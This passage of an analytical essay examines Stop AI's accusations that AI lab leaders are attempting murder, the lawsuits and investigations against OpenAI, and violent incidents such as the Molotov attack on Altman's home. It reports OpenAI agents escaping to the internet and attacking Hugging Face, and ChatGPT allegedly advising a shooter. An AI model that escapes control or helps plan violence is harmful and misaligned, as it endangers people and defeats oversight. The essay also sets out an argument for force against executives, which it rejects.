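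The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on June 9, 2026. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, or about seven after credits, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but there are no reports of an appeal against the conviction.

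District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The verdict did not settle whether Altman endangers public safety, because the jury was judging what Kaufmyn did at a door, and nobody had charged OpenAI or its executives. One of her trespassing counts applied only to interference with a "lawful business", so by convicting her the jurors accepted that OpenAI was one. But someone who runs a lawful business can still commit a crime, and the verdict would not stop a prosecutor from charging an executive.

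An acquittal wouldn't have shown that Altman is a criminal either. The necessity defence requires a danger, but the danger doesn't have to be anyone's fault. For example, someone may break into a cabin to escape a blizzard. If the jury had accepted the defence, it would have found that a reasonable person could think the blockade necessary, without finding lab leaders guilty of an offence.

### Lawsuits against the companies

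Since Kaufmyn's conviction, government lawyers have begun making accusations like Stop AI's, mostly in civil court. Their main evidence is the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during testing, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. This is far better evidence of recklessness than a remark about "lights out", because it concerns specific dangers that the company allegedly knew about at the time.

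Bonta is suing OpenAI's corporate entities, not Altman, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants court orders and financial penalties. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and a civil case lets him leave open which it was. The difference would matter in a criminal case, because ignoring the signs looks like recklessness, while missing them may be only carelessness. California also treats public nuisance as a misdemeanor, which is probably the closest it has to a general crime of endangering the public, but Bonta has not brought that charge.

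On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies to freeze the development of the most advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, follows Stop AI's reasoning closely. The lawyers write that the companies predict catastrophe, have no realistic plan to prevent it and "must be stopped". They quote Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world without mentioning that he may have been joking. They also quote stronger evidence, an essay from the same year in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The nonprofits are asking for an injunction, so nobody will go to prison if they win.

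### Criminal investigations and proposed crimes

Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but on different grounds from Stop AI's. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced on April 21 that prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University, and said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). According to Law360, his theory is that the chatbot was an accomplice because it gave advice on weapons, timing and location, and he was considering whether the corporation could be criminally liable (*Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026).

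ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company or someone in it was guilty. Unlike Stop AI's accusation, the case has actual victims, but it would not test whether building AGI is a crime. A prosecutor could win it without mentioning extinction, and the remedy might be a safer chatbot.

Florida also sued OpenAI in civil court on June 1, in a complaint that names Altman personally and treats ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, 2026). In September, Uthmeier asked the court to halt OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, named Altman in an investigation too. He announced a subpoena to the company over the Hugging Face attack but did not call the investigation criminal (Alabama Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation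 Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Some politicians want to create new crimes. Uthmeier has proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). In Congress, Sanders and Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would impose up to 20 years in prison on anyone who tries to violate or get around a ban on superintelligence or a pause on advanced AI. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The Act's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, so it also covers AGI.

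The bill would remove most of the difficulties a prosecutor faces today. Building the forbidden system would itself be the crime, just as building a nuclear weapon without permission is, so a jury would not have to decide how likely extinction was or whether the benefits justified the risk. But Congress has not passed the bill, and even if it did, prosecutors could not use it to charge Altman for anything he had done before it became law, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

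## Does calling lab leaders murderers encourage violence?

Someone who believes that Altman is trying to murder everyone, and sees that no prosecutor will charge him, may start thinking about other ways to stop him. Most people accept that you may use force, even deadly force, against a man who is about to kill an innocent person, if nothing less will stop him. Combined with Stop AI's statement about "attempted murder of everyone", that ordinary belief leads to a conclusion the group rejects:

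1. The people running OpenAI are trying to kill everyone.
2. You may use force against people who are trying to kill, if only force will stop them.
3. Only force will stop the people running OpenAI.
4. So you may use force against them.

The weak point in the argument for violence is the claim that only force will work. Killing a chief executive would not stop AGI, because his company would replace him and its rivals would carry on. It would also discredit everyone who had asked for a ban. John Sherman, the podcast host, made that last point when he publicly begged Kirchner not to hurt anyone, warning that violence "would fail miserably". But Stop AI has made it harder for its listeners to reject the claim that only force will work. It has called the US government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI, and Reichstadter described the threat as imminent when he chained OpenAI's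 doors. Someone who believes both may see no alternative to force.

Accusing lab leaders of "recklessness" instead of "murder" does not remove the risk of encouraging violence. You may also use force to stop a drunk driver from plowing into a crowd, even though he wishes nobody harm. So the worry applies to any sincere claim that a few people are about to get everyone killed. The word "murderer" also makes those people villains. A banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" is about a technology, whereas "These people want to see you dead" is about particular people, who could be attacked at home.

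Reichstadter came close to making the whole argument himself. In September 2024 he wrote that if people treated AGI developers with "reasonable precaution" in proportion to the danger they were knowingly creating, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He did not tell anyone to shoot, but the sentence is hard to read as anything other than a claim that shooting them would be proportionate. Weiss-Blatt, who republished the post in Techdirt, notes that Stop AI said it did not allow even joking about violence. Reichstadter's protests have been nonviolent. The post was almost certainly legal, because under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) American governments can punish someone for advocating violence only if he means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

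Weiss-Blatt's argument is more about talk of doom in general than the word "murderer". She thinks warnings of imminent extinction create conditions in which vulnerable people "could be dangerously radicalized". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes her as saying that this can happen "even without explicit calls for violence". Weiss-Blatt deserves some credit for foresight, because she asked on Twitter in December 2024 whether the movement was creating the next Unabomber, almost a year before Kirchner disappeared. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, similarly described Kirchner as a young man in a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes".

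### Sam Kirchner

According to Morgan, Hall says that Kirchner hit him and then told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner then apologized and, by Stop AI's account, agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Members were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20, 2025. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone behind.

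It is unclear what he had threatened to do. People who called the police that day said he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the police warned that he might be armed. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon or any means of getting one. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place and to take off their badges when they left, but no attack followed.

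A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed a hearing over the blockade. There are no reports of charges over the alleged assault or threats. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing, and there have been no reports since then that he has been found.

Kirchner is a poor example of violent language radicalizing its audience, because he had been making the attempted murder accusation himself for more than a year. A simpler explanation is that the same belief led to both the accusation and his despair. His friends told reporters that he was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister, and Kaufmyn could tell that he was "really depressed". The only person he is known to have been accused of hurting was a fellow activist, in a quarrel over money.

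But his case does show how a belief in imminent doom can weaken ordinary restraints. On the 2024 podcast, Kirchner said that he and his colleagues didn't care about their criminal records, since a record doesn't matter if everyone will be dead soon. He was talking about getting arrested at sit-ins, but the same reasoning would remove one of the main deterrents to much worse crimes.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

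The second case is far more serious. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home before dawn on April 10, 2026. It set fire to the top of a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

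Police found kerosene on Moreno-Gama, along with a document titled "Your Last Warning" that listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, according to Local News Matters' *Suspect in attack on Sam Altman's home faces arson, attempted murder charges* (2026). The document discussed "our impending extinction". In a passage that authorities attribute to him, the writer said that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he must "lead by example", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

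Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder for allegedly trying to kill Altman and a security guard. Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder too, but in Moreno-Gama's case prosecutors have a document that they say shows an intent to kill. Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm.

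No court is reported to have convicted Moreno-Gama. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. In a bail decision later that month, Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Wine also acknowledged that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill.

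His lawyers say that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. One of the lawyers said he had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI (Newsday, 2026). In June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). There is no report that they found her.

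The latest news of the case is from July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that his lawyers were not seeking it for now. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, when a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. No outcome has been reported.

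His known connection to Stop AI is slight. The group says that several months before the attack, he joined its public online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him a firm yes, and he never posted there again. If this account is right, he was already thinking about violence, or at least about discussing it, when he joined, so the forum probably didn't give him the idea. But he could have read the group's public statements before then, and the only account of the exchange comes from Stop AI, which has an obvious interest in how it sounds.

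He spent much longer around PauseAI, the more cautious group. He joined its Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none of them explicitly called for violence, though it flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI forbids violence and lawbreaking. So if a movement's language influenced him, it may have been milder than Stop AI's.

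### Did the language cause the violence?

Two cases can't show whether calling people murderers makes violence more likely. A researcher would have to compare people who heard the accusation with similar people who hadn't. Here there is only one man who made the accusation and another who may never have heard it.

People can also get the belief that extinction is near from many sources other than Stop AI. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that activists "cling to dire predictions" such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humans. Altman himself signed a public warning about extinction. If a frightened young man can come to believe in "our impending extinction" by reading the people who build AI, Stop AI can't be solely to blame for that belief.

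Hostility to AI is not always about extinction, either. The same report describes an unknown attacker who fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman in April 2026 and left a note reading "no data centers".

Mental illness is a strong rival explanation for both men's behavior, but it doesn't rule out an effect of language. Someone may attack a stranger because he is psychotic, yet choose which stranger because of what he has been reading. The effect could also be real but very rare. If an accusation moved one listener in a million to violence and 20 million people heard it, there would be about 20 attacks, even though nearly everyone who heard it could truthfully say that it never made them want to hurt anybody. The peacefulness of most activists is therefore weaker evidence against an effect than it seems.

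Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like these, but he also warned against ignoring them. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who opposed machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders in April 2026, similarly said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". That may well have helped some angry people, but Kirchner had more nonviolent organizing to do than almost anyone and reportedly lost faith in it anyway.

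### What Stop AI has done about it

Stop AI behaved well when it believed that one of its founders might be dangerous. It kept him away from its money, expelled him, told the police and contacted security staff at the major AI companies it was trying to shut down. Then it named him publicly. Even City Journal gave the group credit for raising the alarm. The group also said, "We wish no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence." At a vigil soon afterwards, a speaker called the lives of AI company workers sacred.

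Stop AI's message was already changing under Hall. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group now also talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, because "we don't want the message to be all doom". After the attack on Altman's home, the group said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence in "actions and statements". It also said it had removed both founders in 2025, although Morgan writes that Reichstadter left.

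The change was not a clean break, though. Stop AI made its statement about attempted murder shortly after its members had elected Hall.

After Kirchner vanished, Ellen, by then an adviser to the group, proposed a different change, asking people on X to stop saying that "AGI may kill us all by 2027". He had a point, because a short deadline makes slow remedies such as lobbying and lawsuits look useless. But someone who sincerely expects disaster within a few years can't be asked to keep quiet about it, and before her trial Kaufmyn was still giving reporters a range of one to three years. The accusation of murder is much easier to give up, because there is no good evidence that lab leaders want anyone dead and Stop AI could drop it without hiding anything it knows.

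Altman also asked for calmer language. Hours after the attack, he published a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Altman benefits when his critics soften their tone, but that doesn't make his request unreasonable. He did not ask them to stop warning about the danger.

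### Is prosecution an alternative to force?

Stop AI's supporters can reply that an accusation of murder is a reason to hold a trial. Kirchner said on the podcast that he wanted a prosecutor, who would have to prove the case to a jury, and the accused would have a lawyer. People call politicians war criminals and want them tried in The Hague without wanting anybody to shoot them. This is generally a good reply, because someone who takes an accusation to court accepts that the court may reject it.

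Leaving the crime to the courts works less well for a murder that is supposedly still in progress. If a man is strangling someone in the street, people think first of stopping him, not of prosecuting him. Stop AI described OpenAI's alleged attempt at murder as ongoing. A criminal case can take years, and Kaufmyn's trial over a padlocked door began more than a year after the blockade.

The reply also depends on prosecution being a real possibility, but a charge of attempted murder would fail for lack of intent. Listeners who hoped for a prosecution would eventually find that out. They have already watched a court jail Kaufmyn while Altman remains free, and some may conclude that the law protects the wrong side, though Kaufmyn herself turned to lobbying instead.

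Accusing the companies of recklessness leaves more room for lawful action than calling their leaders murderers. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI for endangering the public, and members of Congress have proposed prison terms for building superintelligence. People can support these efforts without believing that Altman is a murderer. The efforts may fail or come too late, but they give people who think OpenAI is risking their lives an alternative to force.
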